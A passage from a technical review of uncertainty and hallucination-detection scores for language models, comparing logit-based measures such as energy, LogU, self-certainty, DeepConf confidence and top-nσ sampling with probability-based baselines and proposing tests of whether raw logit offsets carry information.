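| Two candidates | 0 | 0.67 | 8.76 | 14.19 | 0.70 |
| Twenty candidates | 0 | 2.10 | 10.79 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| All 1,000 tokens equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

For every score except entropy, a higher value is supposed to mean more confidence. But which of the four predictions ranks as the most confident depends on the score used.

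### The margin, and why interpretability uses logit differences

The margin, z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎, is the gap between the two largest logits and equals the logarithm of their probability ratio. A margin of 2 means the top token is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. The margin shows whether the top two tokens have similar logits but not how many other tokens do, so it is 0 in the last three rows of the second table. Its advantage is that it can be computed from just the top two log-probabilities, so an interface that returns only those is enough.

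Interpretability researchers, who try to work out which parts of a network cause a behaviour, use the same kind of gap between the logits of two tokens they choose. In a standard example, the model is given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers subtract the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary" and test which parts of the model raise the difference.

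One reason to use logit differences is that they are additive. When the divisor in the final normalisation is held fixed, the hidden state h is a sum of the layers' outputs, so the difference between two logits, (wₐ − w_b)·h, splits exactly into one contribution per layer or attention head. Log-probabilities do not split this way, because the log-partition depends on all the contributions together.

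The other reason is the offset, which can change how much each part of the model seems to contribute to a logit. Suppose one part of the toy model writes (2, 0) and another writes (0, 1), which together make the hidden state (2, 1). With the original output matrix, each part adds 2 to Canberra's logit. With the equivalent shifted matrix, the first part adds 12 and the second still adds 2, so the first now looks six times as important. With either matrix, the first part adds 0 to the difference between the Canberra and Sydney logits, and the second adds 1.

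TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library, can remove the offset by centring the output matrix. Its long-standing loading function does this by default, except for models with a soft cap, where centring would change the predictions. Each token's logit is then relative to the average over all tokens. In the toy model, each part then contributes 0.67 to Canberra's logit, whichever matrix the model started with. A user who computes LogU or an energy score from a model loaded this way has already removed the offset, perhaps without noticing. The library can also load the original weights.

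A logit difference measures only the chosen pair of tokens. If disabling a layer lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally and makes "the" the most probable token, the difference doesn't change, although the model no longer gives the answer. The log-probability of "Mary" would fall, so log-probabilities are the better choice when an intervention may damage the whole prediction, or when there is no natural wrong answer to compare with. But they saturate. With two tokens, widening the gap from 5 to 10 raises the top token's log-probability only from −0.007 to −0.00005, so a large effect on a confident prediction would barely change the score.

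### The standard deviation and top-nσ sampling

Samplers, the rules that pick each next token, often discard unlikely tokens before drawing one at random. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, proposed a rule that uses the logits' standard deviation σ. It keeps token i if

zᵢ ≥ M − nσ

where M is the largest logit and n is usually 1. In the toy model, σ is 1.25 and the threshold is 2.75, so the rule keeps Canberra and Sydney and drops Melbourne.

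They present the rule as a reason to look at logits instead of probabilities. In LLaMA-3 8B, most logits form a bell-shaped background, with a few candidates far above it, and softmax squeezes that background into values near zero. But taking logarithms undoes the squeezing. The toy model's log-probabilities have the same standard deviation as its logits, so the threshold becomes −0.35 − 1.25 = −1.60 and the rule keeps the same two cities.

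The rule's advantage appears at high temperatures, which make sampling more random. Dividing the logits by a temperature T shrinks σ and each token's distance from the top logit by the same factor, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature. Min-p, by contrast, keeps tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, which means their logits are at most log 10, or 2.3, below the top. If the software applies a temperature of 2 first, the permitted distance in the original logits doubles to 4.6 and min-p keeps many more tokens. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the rule, uses min-p's distance to choose n. With a typical σ of 2.2, a distance of 2.3 corresponds to n = 1.05.

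On GSM8K with LLaMA-3 8B, the 2024 version reports similar accuracy for top-nσ (78.5%) and min-p (80.5%) at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 3, top-nσ scored 74.6% and min-p 14.8%. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger test with 29 models. At a temperature of 2, coding agents based on three Qwen3.5 models fixed 46% to 62% of a fresh set of software issues with top-nσ and none with top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens that together cover 90% of the probability. At a temperature of 1, most samplers performed about equally well.

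Roush and colleagues also tested why top-nσ works at high temperatures. They had each rule choose its tokens at a temperature of 1 before applying the higher temperature. Min-p and two other probability-based rules then kept their text quality up to a temperature of 3, where they had previously produced nonsense. So top-nσ works at high temperatures because its set of tokens stays fixed, and probability-based rules can keep theirs fixed too by choosing tokens before the temperature is raised.

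σ is less convincing as a measure of uncertainty. Nearly all tokens in a vocabulary are irrelevant to any given position, so σ mostly reflects the spread of their logits, and in the second table it is largest for twenty tied candidates. The 2024 version instead measures confidence by how many standard deviations the top logit is above the mean. This distance was above 10 throughout one generated answer, and higher where top-p kept fewer tokens. However, while subtracting the mean removes the shared offset, dividing by σ also removes any common scale factor, which softmax probabilities depend on. The distance is 1 for logits of 20 and 18 and also for 40 and 36, but softmax gives the top token 0.88 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

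### Self-certainty as an energy score without the offset

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far a prediction is from the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the V tokens a probability of 1/V:

KL(U ‖ p) = Σⱼ (1/V) log((1/V) / pⱼ) = −log V − (1/V) Σⱼ log pⱼ

The average log-probability is the mean logit m minus the log-partition L, so

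self-certainty = L − m − log V

For the toy model, self-certainty is 4.35 − 2.67 − 1.10 = 0.58. The energy of a position is −L, so self-certainty is the negated energy with the shared offset removed, minus the constant log V. The energy tests on unfamiliar images did not include this baseline.

Entropy compares the same two distributions in the other direction, since KL(p ‖ U) = log V − H. It weights each token by its probability, so the leading candidates dominate, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally and, in a real vocabulary, mostly reflects how low the irrelevant tokens' probabilities are. In the second table, self-certainty rises from 8.08 for one candidate to 10.79 for twenty, because each extra candidate lowers the other tokens' probabilities further.

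This is close to what Ma and colleagues wanted from the presidents example, where having several good names to choose from should not count as ignorance. Self-certainty can do this without raw logits, at least when the model gives everything else very low probability. But the score would be just as high if the twenty candidates were guesses.

Kang and colleagues used self-certainty to choose among sampled answers. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 answers to each new mathematics problem, and they used each measure to select one from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Only the selections made with self-certainty kept improving up to 64. Those made with entropy or the average log-probability of the chosen tokens levelled off or got worse after 16. The other measures also tended to favour longer answers, while self-certainty hardly depended on length.

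Across four sets of mathematics and code problems, the average accuracy was:

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.0% |
| First usable sample | 47.9% |
| Highest self-certainty | 52.7% |
| Most common answer | 56.2% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 56.5% |

Self-certainty helps if nothing else is available, but counting answers helps more, and combining the two adds only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where no two answers are the same, so a vote is impossible.

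### DeepConf's token confidence

*Deep Think with Confidence*, or DeepConf, applies a similar score to long chains of reasoning. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the confidence of a position as the negated average log-probability of its k most probable tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pⱼ, over the top k tokens

The name can be misread in two ways. C does not use the probability of the token the model wrote, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. It is also different from self-certainty, although Fu and colleagues use that term for C's average over a chain. C and self-certainty differ only by log V if k covers the whole vocabulary, but k is usually 20. In the second table, self-certainty is highest for twenty tied candidates, where C is lowest.

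Restricting the sum to the top k can make a less certain prediction look more confident. C is lowest, at log k, when k tokens share all the probability equally, and it rises again if the probability spreads to more tokens. A prediction that is flat over 1,000 tokens therefore has a C of 6.91 and looks more confident than a tie among twenty, which has a C of 3.00. Such flat predictions are rare during fluent reasoning, where the method is meant to be used.

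C equals L − z̄, where z̄ is the mean of the top k logits, and LogU's epistemic uncertainty is 1/(1 + z̄). At a given log-partition, a higher z̄ therefore lowers both LogU's epistemic uncertainty and DeepConf's confidence. A high average counts as support for several answers in LogU, but as indecision between them in DeepConf.

To score a chain, DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens and takes the lowest average, the mean of the lowest tenth, or the average at the end of the chain. It then keeps the most confident chains and lets them vote. These are results for 512 chains per problem, with the vote limited to the tenth of chains whose endings were most confident:

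| Model and mathematics competition | One chain | All chains vote | Most confident tenth votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Filtering can help a lot, but it can also remove right answers. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the gain on AIME and the loss in the last row are each about one problem. DeepConf's other mode stops a chain as soon as the chain's confidence falls below a threshold. Fu and colleagues report that this can reduce the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

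An October 2026 audit, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026), casts doubt on whether DeepConf's lowest-window score measures more than chain length. Mallappa sampled 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. On MATH500, the score had an AUROC of 58.5%, while preferring shorter chains reached 71.5%. On GSM8K, the two were about equal, at 62.5% and 63.6%. After removing the part of the score that length explains, its AUROC was 48.6% on MATH500 and 52.0% on GSM8K, which is about chance.

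The explanation is partly statistical. Confidence drifts slowly over a chain and has more chances to fall in a longer one, so longer chains tend to have lower minimums even if their reasoning is no worse. Mallappa checked this within single chains. On MATH500, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the measured part of a chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, but by only 0.15 when the tokens were shuffled to remove the slow drift.

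The audit used one small model, so its results may not hold for the larger ones that Fu and colleagues tested. Better voting could also have raised accuracy on MATH500 by at most half a percentage point, because the majority was right for 92.0% of problems and at least one chain was right for only 92.5%. Still, chain length is easy to measure, and the main DeepConf comparisons do not include it as a baseline.

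### Detecting false answers from probabilities alone

Removing the offset does not prevent a score from detecting errors. First-token confidence, which matched a ten-sample method in the tests described at the start, is

φ = 1 − H/log K

where H is the entropy of the K = 100 most probable tokens at the first word of the answer, rescaled to add up to 1. It is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all K are equal.

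φ's lead over agreement in meaning among the ten samples was 3.6 points on PopQA, which asks about facts such as a person's occupation, but only 1.6 on TriviaQA, where answers vary more in length and wording. Gabriel and Wang also asked whether sampling adds anything once φ is known. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by 2.1 points. So for short factual answers, one probability distribution already contains most of the information that ten samples provide.

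PRO, short for "probability only", works with whole answers. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, sample ten answers, keep the K most probable and compute

PRO = −log p_K − Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p_K)

where p_K is the probability of the least probable answer kept. This is the entropy the model would have if all the remaining probability belonged to answers exactly as likely as that one. Other answers can only be less likely, provided the K kept are really the top K, so the true entropy is at least this high. For answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, PRO is 1.57. With K = 1 it reduces to the negative log-probability of the best answer, here 0.69.

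Nguyen and colleagues tested five models of 2 to 40 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. PRO had an average AUROC of 73.9%, compared with 71.5% for the best answer's log-probability, 70.9% for semantic density (a method that compares meanings) and 61.8% for semantic entropy. The comparison favours PRO somewhat, because they used about 100 labelled questions for each combination of model and dataset to set the probability below which PRO drops answers, while the plain log-probability has nothing to tune. Two of the 15 combinations, both with Llama 2 13B, account for about two-thirds of PRO's lead over the log-probability. The plain log-probability is therefore a strong baseline, but most raw-logit papers leave it out.

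HALT trains a detector instead of using a fixed formula. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, record the 20 highest log-probabilities at every token of an answer, add five summary features such as entropy, and feed the sequence to a small recurrent network with 5 million parameters. They trained it on about 60,000 labelled answers and tested it on ten kinds of task, six of which did not appear in the training data. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false and faithful answers:

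| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| HALT, on Llama 3.1 8B's log-probabilities | 67.0 |
| The 20 log-probabilities without the added features | 61.6 |
| Only the written token's log-probability and features | 59.3 |
| Best classifier that ignores the order of tokens | 43.0 |
| Lettuce, a detector that reads the text | 64.0 |
| A text detector trained on HALT's data | 61.9 |

The largest gain comes from tracking the token probabilities across the answer instead of averaging them. Answer length does not explain this gain, since length alone had an AUROC of 56%, compared with 72% for HALT. Most of these answers came from other sources, and Llama only computed the probability of each token. HALT therefore mainly measures the probabilities Llama assigns to an answer's tokens, as with the small proxy model that scored a closed model's answers.

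The detector does not transfer well between models. When it was applied to Qwen 2.5 7B's log-probabilities, its macro-F1 fell from 67.0 to 54.0, close to the 50.7 of weighted random guessing. Models spread their probabilities differently, so a threshold or detector has to be fitted to each one.

### Two cases with the same distribution

None of these scores distinguishes a tie between two known answers from a tie between two guesses, and adding more statistics of the same distribution does not help. Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, offer a software package of such statistics, all computed after softmax despite its name. One is varentropy, the variance of the tokens' surprisal. They interpret high varentropy together with high entropy as a sign that the model is uncertain between distinct options. But an exact tie between two tokens has a varentropy of 0, because both have the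 same surprisal, while logits of 20 and 18 give 0.42.

A sequence gives a detector more information than a single position does. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model makes a mistake in the first step of solving an equation and then calculates correctly, yet self-certainty stays lower in the later steps than in a solution without the mistake. HALT can use such traces, so it may distinguish two positions that look alike on their own. But if two sequences have the same probabilities at every position, their logits can differ only in the offset, and HALT's output must be the same for both.

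## Testing whether raw logits add to probabilities

A raw-logit score is worth computing only if the offsets help separate right answers from wrong ones. Whether they do depends on the model. Anyone with the model's weights and a few hundred answers labelled right or wrong can check this with four tests, starting with the easiest to run.

### Re-centring the output matrix

The first test subtracts t times the mean row from every row of the output matrix, as Kadav and colleagues did for quantisation. The mean logit m at each position becomes (1 − t)m, so it is zero at t = 1 and changes sign at t = 2. A user can do this without editing the model by saving each answer's logits in 32-bit precision and subtracting t·m from all the logits at each position. After confirming that the probabilities are unchanged, the user recomputes the score and its AUROC for each t.

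In this invented example, the score is the average of the top logits over an answer's tokens:

| Answer | Centred score | Mean logit | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 1 | Score at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 | 3 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Right | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| AUROC | | | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The original logits rank the answers best and the reversed offset ranks them worst, so the offset helps the score here. If the AUROC were the same for every t, the offset would make no difference, and the user could work from log-probabilities instead. If it were highest at t = 1, the offset would only be adding noise.

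LogU and Semantic Energy need a further check, because adding one constant to every logit at every position can change how they rank answers. Their AUROC could fall at t = 1 because centring removes the logits' average offset, even if the variation between positions was useless. To separate these two effects, the user can add the average of m over all positions back to the centred logits. If the AUROC then recovers, the variation contributed nothing. For LogU, the leading logits must also stay positive at every t.

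Detecting a small difference in AUROC requires many answers. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 75% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With 1,000 of each, it is about 1.1. Since both versions of the score use the same answers, the best approach is to resample the questions many times, recompute both AUROCs each time and measure the spread of the difference between them.

A better AUROC with the original offset shows that the offset has a usable correlation with correctness in that checkpoint, but not that it measures knowledge. The offset might be higher for a subject or style of question that the model happens to answer well. Fine-tuning could also remove the correlation.

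### Comparing tokens with the same probabilities

Re-centring can show that the offset improves a particular score, but entropy may still be better than that score with or without the offset. The next test checks whether raw logits add information beyond the probabilities. It uses one token per question, such as the first word of the answer, and groups tokens with nearly the same top probability and entropy. Within each group, it checks whether the log-partition is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

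Here are ten answers from each of two invented models:

| Model | Top probability | Entropy | Log-partitions, right | Log-partitions, wrong | AUROC in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 26, 24, 22, 20 | 23 | 50% |
| A | 0.4 | 1.6 | 13 | 16, 14, 12, 10 | 50% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 26, 24, 22, 20 | 19 | 100% |
| B | 0.4 | 1.6 | 17 | 16, 14, 12, 10 | 100% |

Over all ten of model A's answers, the log-partition has an AUROC of 80%, the same as the top probability alone. The log-partition is high only where the model is confident, and within each bin it does no better than guessing. In model B, the log-partition separates the answers within both bins, and its overall AUROC is 96%.

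Even model B's result would not prove that the offset matters. The log-partition also depends on the gaps between logits, and two distributions can have the same top probability and entropy but different tails. It would therefore help to repeat the test with the mean logit in place of the log-partition, and again with the negative of the mean log-probability. If only the second works, the complete list of probabilities is enough.

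Exact matches are rare in real data, so an alternative is to train a simple classifier on the top probability, entropy and the chosen token's log-probability, then add the log-partition as an input and see whether predictions improve on new questions.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, prove a bound that helps to interpret the result. If I is the mutual information between a score and correctness, and p is the share of right answers, then

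|AUROC − ½| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p)))

With half the answers right and I = 0.02, the AUROC cannot exceed 70%. But a score can be informative and still have an AUROC of 50%, for example if wrong answers have either very high or very low log-partitions and right answers are in between. Plotting the log-partitions in each bin can reveal this pattern.

They also construct a case in which entropy fails completely. A model chooses with equal probability between a right and a wrong answer that first differ at one token, and every other token is certain. Both answers then have the same entropy at every position. The log-partition is also the same at the token where they first differ, because both choices come from the same logits, so it could separate the answers only at later tokens. The matched test should therefore compare answers to different questions rather than several samples for the same question.

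Liang and colleagues group methods that use logits with those that use probabilities because the two "describe the same prediction". A model like B would not contradict this, because its offset would not affect which token comes next, though it would still correlate with whether the answer is right.

### Several known answers or none

LogU is supposed to distinguish a model that can give several right answers to a question from one that can give none. Testing this requires two groups of questions with similar entropy at the first word of the answer. In one group, nearly all of the 20 answers sampled for each question are right, and they include at least three different right answers. In the other, the samples vary as much but nearly all are wrong.

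If the raw score separates the groups and its centred version does not, the result supports the claim. If both separate them, the gaps between logits are enough. If neither does, LogU's label "I know more than one answer" has no basis in that model.

Both groups need questions of the same form. Otherwise, a score might differ between "Name a president" and "Where was this bishop born?" because of their form rather than the model's knowledge. One solution is to ask for "a novel by" a famous author in one group and an obscure author in the other. But rare names could also change the offset, so a control group should use the same obscure authors with a list of their novels in the prompt. If the score is still low, it probably reflects the rare names and not a lack of knowledge.

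The closest existing result is from Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who found that Semantic Energy barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. They did not compare questions the model could answer with ones it could not.

A raw-logit score should also be tested against a strong baseline on such questions. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared 13 ways of detecting false answers. On AmbigQA, the best method for all four models was CoCoA, which uses only probabilities and text. It multiplies an answer's uncertainty by the answer's average difference in meaning from other samples. The study did not include Semantic Energy, which needs access to the model's internals.

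### Moving a threshold between twin models

If a score measured an amount of evidence, the same threshold should work for two models trained on the same text. Kim's two versions of GPT-2, one trained further with z-loss and one without, would suit this test because they predict text almost equally well. Such small models answer few factual questions correctly, so the task could be predicting the next word of a Wikipedia sentence.

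The user sets a threshold on one model so that it flags 5% of right answers, then applies it unchanged to the other. Suppose right answers have log-partitions around 40 without the penalty and around 11 with it. A threshold of 30 would flag almost every answer from the model with the penalty. AUROC would not reveal this problem, because each model's answers could still be ranked correctly.

An entropy threshold serves as a control, since it should transfer between the twins because their probabilities are similar. If it doesn't, the models differ in more than their log-partitions. Unrelated models are less suitable because even a detector based on probabilities can fail to transfer between them, as HALT did between Llama and Qwen.

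If only the raw-logit threshold fails, the raw logit may still be useful if recalibrated for each model, but its value does not measure evidence on a common scale. If it outperforms log-probability only in the model trained without z-loss, that advantage probably came from variation in the log-partition, which z-loss suppresses.

Thresholds matter because people can check only a limited number of flagged answers. Pawar and colleagues therefore report how many false answers each method catches when it is allowed to wrongly flag between 1% and 15% of the other answers. They found that even CoCoA, which needs no labelled training data, requires a carefully calibrated threshold.

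### How labels, length and pooling distort AUROC

Most of these tests need labels for right and wrong answers, and automatic labels contain errors. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that the harm depends on whether the errors are related to the score. Unrelated errors only pull the AUROC towards 50%. If a share a of the answers labelled right are right, and a share b of those labelled wrong are wrong, then

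measured AUROC = ½ + (a + b − 1)(true AUROC − ½)

With a = b = 0.9, true AUROCs of 75% and 70% become 70% and 66%. The better score stays ahead.

Labelling errors can reverse the ranking of uncertainty scores when they depend on something that a score also depends on. The main example is answer length. Correctness labels often come from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "Rome", the answer "Rome" gets 1, but "The capital of Italy is Rome" gets 0.29 and counts as wrong at the usual threshold of 0.5. A score that treats long answers as uncertain will then appear to detect errors.

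Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven kinds of label, on four models and four datasets. The scores ranked differently depending on the kind of label. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges' labels matched theirs most closely.

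This fits LogU's results on TruthfulQA, where its average lead over entropy fell by about half when a language model replaced BLEURT as the judge. But if the judge model also helps to compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes may affect both the score and the label.

Pooling, which combines token scores into one score for an answer, can also make that score depend on the answer's length. Adding c to every logit adds cT to a sum over T tokens, so with a large positive offset a summed raw-logit score mostly measures length. Averaging avoids this, but a minimum, such as DeepConf's lowest-window score, still tends to fall as answers get longer. If token scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected minimum is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean for 5 tokens and 2.51 for 100.

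The choice of pooling can also matter more than the choice of score, as it did for the raw logit in the spilled-energy experiments. In a fair comparison, researchers therefore choose the pooling for each score from the same set of options, using questions kept out of the final test. They also include answer length as a baseline.

### Independent comparisons on whole answers

Three groups that did not develop the raw-logit scores have compared them with simpler ones. Srey and colleagues compared ten scores, including energy, which is based on the log-partition, on five models and three sets of factual questions. Zhou and colleagues tested LogU on three models and three datasets. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) used Semantic Energy as a baseline for their own detector. They tested two models, OLMoE and Gemma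 4 26B. Both are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token.

None of these studies includes any of the four tests, and neither do the papers that introduced LogU, Semantic Energy and spilled energy. Rajwal and colleagues came closest when they ranked scientific hypotheses, because their two scores differed only in the average log-partition.

The table shows how often each raw-logit score had a higher AUROC than the simpler scores. Where a study reports perplexity, the table uses it in place of log-probability, because perplexity and average log-probability rank answers identically.

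| Raw-logit score | Against average log-probability | Against entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, five models | Better in 7 of 15, worse in 8 | Better in 3 of 15, worse in 12 |
| LogU, three models | Better in 2 of 9, level in 1, worse in 6 | Not compared |
| Semantic Energy, OLMoE | Better in 5 of 5 | Better in 5 of 5 |
| Semantic Energy, Gemma 4 | Worse in 5 of 5 | Level in 1 of 5, worse in 4 |

### Energy and LogU against simpler scores

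Averaged over the 15 combinations, energy has an AUROC of 66.3%, perplexity 69.3% and entropy 74.2%. The individual results, with energy first and entropy second, are:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9%, 73.5% | 50.3%, 69.0% | 55.3%, 33.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 80.5%, 83.3% | 76.2%, 77.1% | 87.6%, 87.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1%, 72.8% | 54.8%, 74.0% | 39.4%, 79.1% |
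| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9%, 84.6% | 74.1%, 76.3% | 69.9%, 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5%, 76.9% | 67.5%, 82.3% | 77.0%, 77.4% |

Energy's three wins are all on PopQA. One is by only half a point, and another, for Qwen3-4B, is large only because entropy ranked the answers in the wrong order.

Energy also tended to rank answers in the wrong order for Gemma 2 on PopQA. Srey and colleagues trained a small network on labelled answers to convert each score into a probability of being right, which raised the AUROC from 39.4% to 63.1%. Reversing the score alone would give 60.6%, so most of the gain came from learning to reverse it.

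The results for Llama and Gemma resemble those of Rajwal and colleagues. In Llama 3.2 3B, energy beat perplexity on all three datasets, and Rajwal and colleagues found that the raw logit beat log-probability in a Llama 3.2 model of the same size. In Gemma 2, raw-logit scores did worse than probability-based ones in both studies, although one used the 9-billion-parameter version and the other the 2-billion. This agreement across tasks as different as factual questions and scientific hypotheses suggests that how useful the log-partition is depends on the model family.

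Still, energy's lead over perplexity in Llama 3.2 3B is not evidence that the offset is informative. Energy and entropy both describe the whole distribution at a position, while perplexity uses only the chosen tokens. Entropy, which doesn't depend on the offset, also beat perplexity on the same three datasets and beat energy on two of them.

Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly in this study, with an AUROC below 50% for all five models on SciQ. The results evidently depend heavily on the settings, so the scores may rank differently in other experiments.

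LogU also lost more often than it won. Its average AUROC across the nine combinations in the study by Zhou and colleagues was 64.0%, compared with 68.5% for the average log-probability:

| Model | TruthfulQA: LogU, log-probability | TriviaQA: LogU, log-probability | Mathematics: LogU, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | 54.1%, 59.7% | 68.3%, 77.4% | 66.6%, 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.2%, 59.1% | 77.3%, 77.4% | 56.5%, 63.5% |
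| Gemma 3 12B | 48.9%, 54.5% | 61.1%, 80.6% | 79.1%, 68.3% |

The paper's text reports a strong LogU result for Gemma on TruthfulQA, but its table shows 48.9% there and the strong result, 79.1%, for mathematics. The study does not include entropy, the main baseline in LogU's original experiments, so its results do not directly contradict the original ones. Together, the results show that beating entropy in one setting does not guarantee beating log-probability in another.

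### Semantic Energy on two mixtures of experts

Semantic Energy had the most uneven results. These are average AUROCs over five datasets:

| Score | OLMoE | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Energy | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Semantic entropy | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Token entropy | 38.1% | 60.4% |
| Perplexity | 17.2% | 60.8% |

On OLMoE, Semantic Energy scored close to the 88.2% achieved by the best of Fonseca and colleagues' trained detectors. On Gemma 4, it did slightly worse than guessing. Gemma 4's soft cap may have contributed, but the study does not test this.

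The OLMoE result is less impressive than it looks, because an AUROC of 17.2% for perplexity means that false answers usually had the lower perplexity, and reversing the score would give 82.8%. Something other than ordinary confidence seems to separate right from wrong answers. It could be answer length, which the comparison doesn't include as a baseline.

On two of the datasets, the models also answered each question once with supporting text and once without it. Answers without the text are more likely to be false, so a score that depends on whether the text is present could do well. This can't explain the results on the other three datasets, where Semantic Energy still reached 80.5% to 90.7% on OLMoE. Re-centring OLMoE's output matrix would show whether the offset was responsible.

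Probabilities can partly distinguish right answers from false ones even when all the samples agree, the case for which Ma and colleagues designed Semantic Energy. Pawar and colleagues computed an uncertainty score from the entropy of the most probable tokens and the variation in confidence between samples. Among questions whose samples all had the same meaning, the median score was higher for false answers than for right ones on six of seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the false answers, depending on the dataset, scored as more certain than the median right answer. To be useful here, a raw-logit score would have to detect some of the errors that this score misses.

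### Raw logits at single tokens

Studies of individual tokens avoid most of the problems with pooling. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the false passages. They recomputed the logits for responses from three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral 7B. For every token, they recorded entropy, perplexity, the token's probability and raw logit, and the mean and variance of all logits.

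This study includes the mean logit, so it tests the offset on its own. Entropy was the best signal at the first token of a false passage, where it and perplexity both had an AUROC of nearly 80% in all four models. At later tokens, every signal was only slightly better than guessing. The typical false passage was six to eight tokens long, so averaging over the whole passage would dilute most of the signal.

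Snel and Oh reversed any signal whose average AUROC was below 50%, so the raw logit and the mean logit did not perform worse than entropy merely because higher values were read in the wrong direction. They might still add information to entropy, since a weak signal can be useful when combined with a stronger one. The matched-probability test would check this.

*UT-ACA* tested simple logit scores on a different task, deciding when a model needs to see more of a long document. The researchers let Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read only part of a biography and labelled the tokens it produced. The margin between the top two logits was 55.5% accurate. This was slightly less accurate than the standard deviation of the ten largest logits, but the margin found more of the uncertain tokens, 48.1% of them. The margin did poorly partly because the labels count replies such as "I don't know" as uncertain, and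 the model often produces these with a large margin. Like the standard deviation, the margin cancels any offset shared by all the logits, so its poor result is not evidence against raw logits either.

A trained evidential detector in the same experiment is more relevant to LogU's idea of evidence because its network was trained to produce evidence. It was 58.3% accurate when it flagged tokens by the Dirichlet's uncertainty, which falls as total evidence rises, but 70.9% accurate when it used the Dirichlet's average probability, which ignores the total.

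### Gaps in the larger benchmarks

Larger comparisons could settle how often raw logits help, but they tend to omit scores based on them. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 uncertainty methods on five models, but its table of existing methods includes neither LogU nor an energy score. The methods that did best overall measured agreement between sampled answers.

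In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, from factual questions to code and tool use. Their likelihood-based detectors start from probabilities. How well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model, which is a reason to test raw-logit scores just as widely. The benchmark's code is public and its models have open weights, so adding a raw-logit score and its centred version would take little work.
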